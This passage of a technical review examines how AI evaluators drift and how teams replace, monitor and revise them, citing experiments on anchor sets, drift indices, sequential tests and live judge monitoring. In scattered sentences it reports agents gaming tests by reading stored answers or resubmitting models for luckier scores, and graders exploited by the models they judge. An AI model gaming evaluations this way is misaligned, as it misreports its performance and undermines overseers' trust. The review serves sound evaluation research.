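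The losses can add up because the bound limits each evaluator's loss only relative to its predecessor. With $\eta = 0.03$, ten replacements could in principle lower the score by 60 points without ever breaking the guarantee. That would take bad luck every time, and most replacements should be improvements, but the earlier example of successors that each changed 2% of verdicts has the same weakness. Medical software has a similar problem called *bio-creep*, in which regulators approve a series of updates that are each slightly worse than the last.

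If the program instead tests every candidate on the entire anchor set, and each candidate always gives the same verdict on the same case, there is no estimation error. Every replacement then gets at least one more case right than its predecessor, so an anchor set of $N$ equally weighted cases allows at most $N$ replacements.

Even exact scores measure only what the anchor set tests. Suppose an anchor set of 100 cases includes two of harmful flattery, and the incumbent gets 80 right, including both flattery cases. A challenger that corrects three other mistakes but accepts the flattery gets 81 right and replaces it. Sensitivity to flattery falls from 100% to zero, which is value drift, but the change is an improvement under the rule. If the set contained no flattery, the challenger could accept it without losing any points.

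Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can drift if the anchor set is weak, noisy or biased. They add that a good anchor set also limits progress, because it confines evaluators to distinctions that its labels already make. The benefit of an anchor may also appear only over many rounds, which the DynamicRubric experiment could not test because it ran for a single round.

### Discarding old scores

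An agent's past scores are misleading once the evaluator has changed. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 40 of a writer's 50 papers, and its stricter replacement accepts 2 of the next 10. The writer's combined acceptance rate is 70%, but the current reviewer accepts only 20%. A search that used the combined rate would keep favouring writers that did well under the old reviewer.

The program therefore records which evaluators affected each score, including those that helped choose or generate the material. After a replacement, it erases every score that depended on the old evaluator but keeps the others, such as results from executable tests. In a run without erasure, outdated scores accumulated until replacements stopped, and the search kept returning to the same agents.

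Scoring everything again can be expensive, so Iacob and colleagues allow replacements only after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on evaluations. Even if each replacement required repeating all earlier evaluations, the total for a budget of $B$ would be less than $2B$, because

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + B < 2B$$

The main runs had a budget of 12,288 evaluations, so this means fewer than 24,576 repeats. Allowing a replacement every 100 evaluations could require about 750,000 repeats. The program usually needs far fewer than the maximum, because it re-scores an old agent only if the search returns to it.

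Erasure removes scores from the search's calculations, but developers should still keep the old verdicts in a log. Comparing the old and new evaluators' verdicts on the same outputs is one of the easiest ways to see what changed.

### Results in coding, grading and paper review

The main comparison is with a similar search whose evaluator never changes. In coding, an AI reviewer judged each program alongside the usual tests. On DeepSWE, a set of long software engineering tasks, the best coder from the search with a changing reviewer solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for the baseline. On Polyglot, an older coding benchmark, the figures were 119 and 116 of 166 tasks (71.7% and 69.9%). Each search ran once per benchmark, so differences of two or three tasks could easily be due to chance.

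The reviewer's verdicts are also unlikely to have caused the gain on DeepSWE. The program replaced the reviewer 11 times, and its cautious score rose from 0.03 to 0.48, but every reviewer before the last accepted more than four fifths of the programs that failed the tests. The best coder appeared after only three replacements, when the reviewer was still accepting nearly everything. The coder may have benefited in another way, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected code it shared with the reviewer or changed both roles. The last reviewer was better at telling good programs from bad ones, but it accepted only 35% of the programs that passed the tests and 21% of those that failed.

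For proof grading, the anchor set was 100 mathematical proofs graded by people. The best grader agreed with the human grades more often than the baseline's grader did, and finding it cost about a third as much. The grader began with no rubric, and the meta-agent wrote one that awarded 7 points for a complete proof, 6 for a minor gap and 1 for substantial but partial progress. A later edit added an instruction to credit valid proofs that differed from the reference solution.

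A further experiment tested whether replacing the grader improves results. With the full method, the final grader agreed exactly with people on 67.3% of 548 proofs. Two control runs that never replaced the grader during the search produced graders with 65.7% and 56.0% agreement. The 95% intervals extend about 10 points either way, so the experiment can't show whether replacement helped.

The clearest warning about evaluator drift comes from the three-grader panel that scored the finished provers, the agents that write proofs. The new grader gave full marks to 12 of 20 proofs by the prover it had helped to select, while the other two graders gave full marks to 8 and 9. On the other three provers' proofs, all three graders gave full marks equally often. The prover may have learned to write what the new grader overrates, or the new grader may recognise correct proofs that the others miss. No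 people graded the proofs, and 20 proofs are too few to settle the question. Without the new grader's marks, the prover's average fell from 4.33 to 4.03 out of 7, about the same as the 4.08 of a prover designed by people.

**Paper review.** The baseline reviewer accepted 45% of human-written papers but between 64% and 86% of AI-written ones, depending on the writer. Its acceptance rate for AI papers was therefore 1.42 to 1.91 times its rate for human papers. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI papers that each displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The new score was

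$$Q_P = \frac{p_+}{2} + \frac{p_-}{4} + \frac{r_P}{4}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the reviewer's accuracy on good and bad papers in the anchor set, and $r_P$ is the share of the collected AI papers that it rejects.

| Reviewer | Human papers accepted | Baseline writer's papers accepted | New writers' papers accepted | Accuracy on human papers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 45% | 64% | 81–86% | 88% |
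| Corrected | 32% | 10% | 29–31% | 80% |

The corrected reviewer accepted papers by the new writers about as often as human papers, but it accepted the baseline writer's papers less than a third as often. It also became too strict on human papers, accepting 32% of a sample in which half deserved acceptance.

Equal acceptance rates show fairness only if the two groups of papers are equally good. No human reviewers read the AI papers to check this. The new score counts every collected AI paper as one that should have been rejected, though some may have been good. This correction therefore changes the standard as well as the evaluator. It also weakens the guarantee, because the collection changes at each replacement. If that change shifts any reviewer's score by up to $\delta$, the limit on the loss rises from $2\eta$ to $2\eta + \delta$.

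### Stopping when outputs have changed too much

A *drift threshold* stops the process if a system has moved too far from where it began. *SAHOO* uses a *Goal Drift Index* (GDI) for this purpose, which combines four measures of how a model's answers differ from its original ones:

| Measure | How it works | Weight |
|---|---|---:|
| Meaning | Half of 1 minus the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) | 0.38 |
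| Distribution | Distance between the embeddings of a group of recent answers and a group of original ones | 0.29 |
| Structure | Average relative change in features such as length and number of lines, each capped at 1 | 0.21 |
| Vocabulary | Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the frequencies of words differ | 0.12 |

The index is the weighted sum, and the process stops if the index exceeds 0.44. A calibration step chose the weights and threshold that best detected human-labelled examples of drift.

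The index can catch gradual change because it compares each version with the original. Nine steps of 0.05 in the same direction would bring the index to 0.45, which is over the threshold.

The process also stops when quality has changed by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row, when the estimated risk that quality will fall back below its earlier peak is high, when it reaches the maximum number of cycles, or when an answer satisfies none of its constraints, such as the rule against inventing facts. The last condition is a weak safeguard, because an answer that invents a fact but meets another constraint doesn't trigger it.

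The experiment covered 189 tasks, divided equally between programming, mathematics and truthful question answering. Qwen3-8B revised its answers for up to 20 cycles. Average quality rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness, and the average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.36. The truthfulness tasks produced 170 constraint violations, more than half of them invented facts, while programming and mathematics produced none.

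These results are weak evidence that the safeguards work. The experiment had no comparison run without them, so it is unknown how much drift or how many violations they prevented. The method as described improves the model only through feedback in a prompt, not retraining, so the experiment did not test drift between trained successors.

Several figures in *SAHOO* conflict. The paper gives the share of tasks that converged (stopped improving before the limit) as both 27.5% and 91.5%. The count beside both percentages is 173 of 189, which is 91.5%, but a figure caption gives the share that did not converge as 72.5%, which matches the lower value. The number of calibration tasks is 6 in one place and 18 in another. The total of 3,780 cycles is exactly 20 for each of the 189 tasks, which is hard to reconcile with some tasks stopping early.

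Even with consistent figures, the index would not measure an evaluator's values. Suppose an evaluator starts to write "acceptable" instead of "harmful" at the end of an otherwise unchanged explanation. If the meaning measure is 0.03, the distribution and vocabulary measures are 0.05 each, and the structure is identical, the index is about 0.03, far below the threshold, even though the verdict has reversed. A new layout could also raise the index by as much as 0.21 without changing any verdict.

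Developers could adapt the idea to evaluators by comparing verdicts on an anchor set instead of the text of the answers. They would have to count changes separately by direction and kind of case, since a total can hide value drift. *SAHOO* acknowledges that if the original model is misaligned, the index measures distance from a bad starting point.

### Dividing an error allowance over many updates

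Another approach is to limit how often the rule accepts a change that isn't an improvement. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) does this with a betting game. The old and new versions attempt the same cases, and a case counts only if exactly one of them gets it right. The stake starts at 1, grows by half each time the new version is the one that's right, and shrinks by half each time the old one is. The new version replaces the old one if the stake reaches 20.

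If the new version is no better, it wins each bet at most half the time, so the average stake can't grow above 1. If more than 5% of such games reached 20 and stopped there, those games alone would bring the average above $0.05 \times 20 = 1$. The chance of accepting a version that is no better is therefore at most 5%, no matter when the developer stops the game.

This test is much stricter than the cautious score. Suppose a challenger gets 81 of 100 anchor cases right and the incumbent 80, with 11 cases that only the challenger gets right and 10 that only the incumbent does. The stake ends at $1.5^{11} \times 0.5^{10}$, or about 0.08, so the test would almost certainly keep the incumbent. If the challenger instead gets 90 right to the incumbent's 80, with 14 wins and 4 losses, the stake ends at about 18, and this clear improvement passes only if the stake reached 20 along the way.

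ZayxShawn tested the betting rule on small Qwen2.5 models that revised their own prompts. When no large improvement was available, the usual rule, which keeps any change that raises the score on 40 problems, accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. On 120 fresh problems, 72% to 100% of those changes did not help. The betting rule accepted fewer than one change per run. In another test, where a real improvement of 18 points was available, it gained only 14 points on average. Some loss is unavoidable because a rule that requires strong evidence will reject some good changes.

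The 5% limit in *PACE* applies to each candidate separately, so the chance of at least one false acceptance grows with the number of candidates, as it does for false alarms in repeated drift tests. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, instead set one error allowance $\delta$ for the entire series and divide it among the tests. One way is to give the $k$th test an error rate of

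$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}\right)$$

When these are added up, each subtracted fraction cancels the next one, so the total never exceeds $\delta$ however many tests there are. The chance of at least one false acceptance is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it is also at most $\delta$. The tests don't have to be independent, but each must be valid given everything that happened before it. Rejected candidates also use up part of the allowance.

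With $\delta = 5\%$, the first test has an error rate of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. In the betting game, the stake would have to reach 40 in the first test and 2,200 in the tenth. A challenger would need at least 10 wins in a row in the first test and 19 in the tenth, compared with 8 if the 5% limit were not divided among the tests.

As a result, later improvements become hard to detect. Wu and colleagues calculate that a test with a 5% error rate and up to 512 observations would accept a certain small improvement 28.7% of the time. As the tenth test in the series, it would accept the same improvement only 4.6% of the time. No test with the tenth test's error rate and the same number of observations could accept it more than 14.6% of the time.

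In a numerical experiment, accepting any change that looked good in a brief trial caused at least one bad acceptance in 76.5% of runs. The divided allowance caused none in 2,000 runs but needed about nine times as many comparisons. A separate 5% limit for each test also caused none, with slightly fewer comparisons than the divided allowance. In simulations with random effects, the divided allowance cut the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Almost all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect. It also rejected a larger number of useful changes, which lowered final performance.

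Wu and colleagues also tested the method on an image classifier. The first update raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points and passed. The second scored 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain on newly drawn images, so under the rule the first remained in place.

If every accepted change truly improves the same fixed measure, the measure never falls, so small losses can't add up as they can under the $2\eta$ bound. With the divided allowance, this holds for the whole series with probability at least $1-\delta$. However, the guarantee assumes that the evaluator stays the same and that candidates can't alter it. Wu and colleagues state that a test under the old evaluation rule can't be used to authorise a change to the rule itself. Pu and colleagues raise a related concern about systems that can revise their own auditing or rollback procedures.

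Neither experiment tested updates to an evaluator. To apply the method to an evaluator, developers would test it using settled human labels as the fixed standard, and they would need newly drawn cases for each test. They could also redraw cases at random from a fixed collection, but the guarantee would then cover only that collection. If people revise the labels because the standard has changed, the old guarantee no longer applies.

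### Which failures each rule can catch

Freezing an evaluator prevents it from changing but gives the models it judges more time to exploit it. In one run by Iacob and colleagues, the reviewer never changed, and by the end it accepted all 75 of the writer's papers in the validation set. Developers who rent a model may not be able to freeze it.

| Failure | Frozen evaluator | Anchored replacement | Drift threshold |
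|---|---|---|---|
| A successor is less accurate | Can't occur while frozen | Caught if the loss is larger than the estimation error | Caught only if outputs change a lot |
| A successor favours different behaviour | Can't occur while frozen | Caught if the anchor set has enough relevant cases | Often missed by measures of text |
| Small losses add up over many successors | Can't occur while frozen | Missed if each is compared only with the last | Caught once the total is large enough |
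| A model exploits the evaluator | Missed | Missed unless the anchor set includes such outputs | Missed if the evaluator hasn't changed |
| The original standard was wrong | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Developers can combine these rules by freezing an evaluator during each training run, then comparing challengers with it on an anchor set between runs and with the first evaluator's stored verdicts. To catch value drift, they can require a challenger to do no worse on each important kind of violation, not just overall. This requires many more labels. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% takes about 100 violations, and with only two flattery cases, one chance error halves the measured sensitivity.

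Developers sometimes have to replace an evaluator even though no challenger is better, for example because the provider is withdrawing the old model. They can then accept a successor that is at most slightly worse. If every successor may be at most 2 points less accurate than the first evaluator, the total loss is limited to 2 points, provided that the test can detect a difference that small. If the limit applied to each successor's immediate predecessor instead, ten replacements could lose 20 points. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 1,750 labelled cases when two evaluators disagree on 9% of cases, as in the earlier example.

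## Evaluators in regular use: revision and monitoring

Rules for replacing an evaluator treat each replacement as a distinct event, but a prompted judge also changes whenever somebody edits its prompt. Several teams have published records of these edits and of how they monitored the judge afterwards. The fullest records come from recommendation systems, software and customer service, so they are better evidence of how teams revise and monitor judges than of how often alignment evaluators drift.

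### Fifty revisions of one prompt

One detailed record comes from alignment research. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models good values from the start of training by adding short first-person comments to about 51 million training documents. A model wrote the comments according to a *constitution*, a set of 35 principles. A judge, Kimi K2.5, helped the researchers choose the writer model and its instructions. The judge scored training material rather than a model's behaviour, but a bias in the judge could still have affected the values of the models trained on the comments.

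Six of the researchers wrote 120 reviews of 83 comments. They and the judge scored each comment from 1 to 5 for relevance, specificity, use of the constitution and tone. The reviewers also decided directly whether to accept each comment, while the judge accepted a comment if its average score was at least 4 and no score was below 3. The researchers discussed changes to the judge's prompt with Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed them. Over about 50 revisions, Cohen's kappa between the judge and the reviewers rose from 0.37 to 0.55, with agreement on about 80% of verdicts.

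Kappa could vary by about 0.13 between runs of the same prompt. Noise of this size can look like progress if developers keep whichever prompt scores highest. If 50 equally good prompts had measured kappas with a standard deviation of 0.04, the best and worst of ten runs would typically differ by about 0.12. The best of the 50 would score about 0.09 above the average by chance, which is half the reported rise. Minder and colleagues therefore tested one change at a time and ignored small movements in kappa.

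The researchers also added and discussed reviews while they were still revising the judge's prompt and the guidelines for the comments, and if a discussion contradicted an individual review, they treated the discussion as the reference. Some of the rise could therefore reflect changes in the reference judgments. They calculated some of the figures after the reviews were final, and they call all the figures illustrative. With only 83 comments, a kappa of 0.55 would also have a 95% interval of roughly ±0.2, although prompts tested on the same comments share part of that error.

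Minder and colleagues then froze the judge and used it to improve the instructions of four candidate writers, revising each set up to about ten times. On a shared set of 5,000 documents, the judge accepted 95.4% of the winner's comments and 93.4% of the runner-up's. Random errors by the judge would affect both writers about equally, but a preference for one writer's style could have decided which one won. The winner's instructions had been tuned to satisfy this judge, so the 95.4% is not an estimate of how many comments people would accept.

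### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

During calibration, the researchers repeatedly compared the judge's reasoning with the reviewers' notes. They discarded edits to the judge that produced the right score for the wrong reason, even though such edits raise agreement. Suppose reviewers reject a comment because it praises fraud, and an edited judge rejects it because it is too long. Agreement rises by one case, but the judge would still accept a shorter comment that praises fraud and reject a long one that condemns it.

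Wrong reasons do further damage if another model acts on them. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that check short explanations of why Netflix recommends a title. When a judge rejects an explanation, the model that wrote it receives the judge's reason and tries again, so a wrong reason leads it to fix the wrong thing.

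Kong and colleagues tested whether checking a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts produces a better judge. They used an automatic procedure to revise the rubric for each of three criteria based on the judge's mistakes. One version of the procedure used only wrong verdicts, while the other also used correct rejections whose reasons differed from those of the human raters. They repeated the comparison with eight random divisions of the labelled data.

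Checking the reasons increased the judge's sensitivity more than checking verdicts alone on the two criteria where the original rubric left room for improvement. (The paper calls this measure specificity because it counts good explanations as the positive cases.) On one of these criteria, the judge also rejected more good explanations. On the other, every revision based on verdicts alone sharply reduced sensitivity, so the verdict-only version kept essentially the original rubric.

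Another AI judge decided whether two reasons matched, and it agreed with human raters on 98.6% of 300 pairs. Kong and colleagues caution that comparing two reasons is easier than judging an explanation. A judge's stated reason also may not be what determined its verdict, so this check is more reliable for exposing bad reasons than for confirming good ones.

### Six rounds with a code judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports six attempts to bring a code-quality judge's scores closer to a set of reference scores. The judge scored 54 software directories on a scale from 1 to 5.

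| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to reduce leniency | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
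| 6 | Reason before score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

The evidence does not fully support the paper's conclusion that rewriting the rubric had reached its limit and that only a change in the order of the output helped. From round 2 to round 5, each result differs from the previous one by a single directory, about as much as results changed when the team re-ran an unchanged test. The edits may have had effects too small to detect with 54 cases.

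The last round added five matches. Even if the new order corrected five scores and made none worse, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided about one time in 16. But the average error fell too, and putting the reason first is easy to try.

Engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39. After tuning on those 15, the judge matched 80% of the engineers' scores. With the same prompt, it matched only 51.9% of the labels across all 54, which implies about 16 matches among the other 39, or 41%. Errors in the model's labels could explain part of the gap, but a developer who reported only the 80% would have greatly overstated the judge's accuracy.

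In an early prototype, an automatic optimiser replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote ordinary text with no scores in it, and the software recorded a 3 for everything. These 3s happened to be closer on average to the human scores than the working judge's scores had been, so the error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken prompt. A person found the fault during an audit. Two reference answers, one very good and one very bad, would also have exposed it, because both would have received a 3.

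The team later ran about 50 rounds of automatic revision, mostly of prompts for agents that review contracts. An AI reviewer approved six revisions that lowered measured performance, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, and the system restored the earlier prompts. These agents were not evaluators, but an edited rubric calls for the same caution, because reading it doesn't show how a judge will apply it.

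Some agents had also scored 47 out of 47 on a contract test by reading stored answers, compared with 68.1% without access to them. Their "pass" on a case whose official answer was wrong revealed this. The team now plants such cases deliberately. Developers could likewise put deliberately wrong labels in an anchor set, because an evaluator that reproduced one would probably have seen the answers.

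Even when nobody cheats, tests on one set of cases can miss changes in how an evaluator judges others. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* found rubric edits that passed benchmark checks but shifted judgments on other data.

### Weekly checks on a live service

Netflix monitored its judges during a five-week experiment with tens of millions of members. The judges assessed hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. Each week, people labelled about 300 explanations from three groups: those that passed at the first attempt, those that passed after revision, and those that the system dropped. Each group's share of the sample stayed fixed so that weeks could be compared, and the sample favoured newly added titles, where Kong and colleagues expected changes to appear first. At least three raters labelled each explanation, and their majority verdict served as the reference.

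Sampling the revised explanations separately was useful because every retry gives a bad explanation another chance to pass. The system allowed three retries, or four attempts in total. If a judge wrongly passes 10% of bad explanations and its errors are independent, there is about a 34% chance that at least one of four bad explanations gets through.

The alert rule compares the judge with the raters. Let $M_J$ be the judge's score on some measure of agreement with the majority, and let $\bar M_H$ and $s_H$ be the mean and standard deviation of the individual raters' scores on the same measure. The system raises an alert if

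$$M_J < \bar M_H - 2 s_H$$

If three raters score 92%, 90% and 88%, the mean is 90%, the standard deviation is 2 points and the judge must score at least 86%. In a week with harder cases, the raters will disagree more and the requirement will fall, so the judge isn't penalised for cases that people also find difficult. But one careless rater also lowers the requirement. If the scores are 95%, 94% and 75%, the judge must score only about 65%. Adding a fixed minimum would prevent the requirement from falling that far.

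An alert starts an automatic revision of the rubric using the new labels. A person must approve the new rubric before it is used, and the old one remains available for rollback. No alert occurred in the five weeks, including for new titles, so automatic revision and rollback remained untested in the live service. Moderate drift could also have gone undetected, because only some of the 300 weekly explanations were bad, and detecting a ten-point fall in sensitivity between two samples takes hundreds of bad cases.

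Members who saw explanations watched slightly more unfamiliar titles than members who saw none. This is evidence that the explanations help, but little evidence about the judges, because no group received explanations that the judges had not checked.

The weekly reviewers also noticed problems that the agreement scores didn't reveal. Some verdicts depended on how confidently an explanation was phrased. Some explanations compared stand-up specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Others met every criterion and still read oddly. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's writing experts revise the guidelines, which both the raters and the judges' rubrics follow. Agreement may then stay high because the raters and judges changed together, so the team would need to keep the old labels to see the revision's effect.

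An alignment team could adopt most of this procedure, including the fixed sampling plan, the comparison with individual raters, the approval step and the stored earlier version. But 300 cases a week might not be enough, because serious misalignment is presumably much rarer than a poor explanation, and a random sample of that size might contain none. Netflix can also drop an explanation that its judge wrongly rejects, whereas an alignment evaluator that is too strict can make a developer misjudge a whole model.

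### When to revise after the cases change

Netflix's monitoring raised no alert, so its experiment could not show how well a judge recovers from drift. Kleinkop and colleagues created drift deliberately to study recovery. They used online-shopping conversations in German and English that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalization. These criteria are closer to alignment than recommendation quality is, but the conversations cover a narrow subject. A judge scored 500 conversation turns in sequence, and the distribution of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214. The judge model stayed the same, but an automatic procedure revised its prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417.

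The table shows how much these revisions reduced the judge's average error compared with an unrevised prompt. Negative values mean the revisions increased the error. The figures are medians from three sequences that started with low-scoring conversations.

| Judge and type of revision | Before the change (turns 164–214) | Just after (215–265) | After the next revision (266–417) | End (418–500) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
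| GPT-5.4-nano, new rubric | 58.0% | −12.1% | 10.8% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, new instructions and examples | 50.6% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 4, new rubric | 59.2% | −11.0% | 16.0% | 38.6% |
| Gemma 4, new examples | 39.7% | 39.5% | 33.8% | 32.1% |

New rubrics helped most before the change, but after it they made the judge perform worse than it would have with the original prompt. Kleinkop and colleagues think the rubrics may have become too specialised to the earlier cases, though they did not establish this. Choosing new examples for Gemma 4 helped less before the change but held up much better after it. By the end, all twelve combinations of judge and method outperformed the unrevised prompt, but most had not regained their earlier advantage.

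Recovery may have been slow partly because of how the procedure chose revisions. By default, it wrote new prompts from the cases since the last revision and compared them on the batch of cases before those. At turn 265, the comparison used turns 96 to 163, all from before the change, so a prompt better suited to cases after the change had no advantage. The comparison did not include any cases from after the change until turn 417. Developers who expect drift should test revisions on both recent and older cases.

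Kleinkop and colleagues also tried revising the prompt whenever the recent error exceeded a threshold. For rubric revisions, a threshold of 0.4 with a window of 20 turns gave an overall error of 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. A threshold of 0.6 with a window of 50 turns gave 0.56, slightly worse than the schedule. For GEPA, a method that revises the whole prompt, the most responsive setting gave 0.49, compared with 0.59 on the schedule, although they report 0.55 in another table for what appears to be the same scheduled condition.

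These gains may come from revising more often rather than from better timing. The overall error was above 0.4 even in the best runs, so the low threshold probably triggered revisions much of the time, up to 25 times in 500 turns instead of six. Revising more often also takes more resources.

The experiment gave the procedure an accurate human score immediately after every turn. In regular use, labels arrive late and contain errors, and a trigger can't respond to mistakes that nobody has labelled yet. This trigger could also miss value drift that replaced random error, because average error doesn't show which replies were scored too high or too low. A judge that scores flattering replies half a point too high and blunt ones half a point too low has the same average error as one that is off by half a point at random.

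### Automated researchers that optimise against safety tests

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner optimised heavily for scores on safety tests and used several checks to see whether the gains were real. They used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to find training methods that reduce alignment failures such as deception or sycophancy. Five agents worked on each of ten failures for up to 48 hours, training small open models and sharing their results.

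Three to five public benchmarks served as the evaluator for each failure. Some used fixed rules to score answers, and others used an AI judge or graded whole interactions. For each benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. With shares of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, an ordinary average would be 0.375, but the geometric mean is 0.

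The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions. A separate program scored their models, and a monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, rejected code that used benchmark data or text from a stronger model. The researchers kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. They used these benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen method with Petri, which played no part in the selection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge in those audits.

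For all ten failures, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. In the Petri audits, the chosen methods reduced the targeted behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length, and they also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Optimising against one benchmark did not produce gains that generalised. In another variant, where the agents had to propose unusual methods, the resulting method for sycophancy scored at least as well on the optimised benchmarks but did worse under Petri, so the benchmarks could not replace the separate audit.

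A further check was supposed to reject methods that damaged a model's general abilities. With 200 test prompts, it could reliably detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. The ability to follow instructions fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and every method passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities stayed the same.

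They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which is the same problem as keeping the best of 50 noisy prompts. One such attempt reached the top three for its failure, but none became a reported method. An agent that tried harder to hide its cheating might have escaped detection.

In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model. This time Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. Chen and colleagues rejected solutions that made the model more aware of being tested or more likely to refuse harmless requests. This blocked two ways of raising the score without improving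 behaviour, but a model could still learn to produce whatever Petri's judge overrates.

These experiments tested fixed evaluators under pressure, so they did not measure evaluator drift. They also required the failure to be known in advance. Without a test for a failure, the agents have nothing to optimise, and a model can get worse in that respect without its score falling.

### What teams disclose about their graders

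In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, Claude models proposed the training methods, checked the code and judged the Petri audits. Ordinary self-preference was less of a concern because the trained models came from other companies and the agents could not train them on Claude's text. The Opus 4.8 experiment was less protected against bias because one Claude model chose the training data for another, and any preference that Claude models share could have influenced the choice.

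Chen and colleagues also report that they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it. This can catch a badly broken scorer, but even if all 25 responses were scored correctly, the upper 95% confidence limit on the scorer's error rate would be about 11%.

Kong and colleagues disclose that Netflix's main judge and the judge that compares reasons belong to the same model family, so their errors may be correlated. For confidentiality, they withhold the model names and the exact criteria, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* likewise uses a single, unnamed model family for every role and acknowledges that its findings may be specific to that family.

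Anthropic's 2026 safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 names the older Claude models that judged it and reports a self-preference test of Mythos 5.1. That test changes only the author's name, so it can't detect an error that an evaluator makes regardless of the author. If an older Claude model and its successor both mistook harmful flattery for kindness, the older model would approve the successor's flattery whatever name was attached. Detecting that error requires human labels or an evaluator that doesn't share it.
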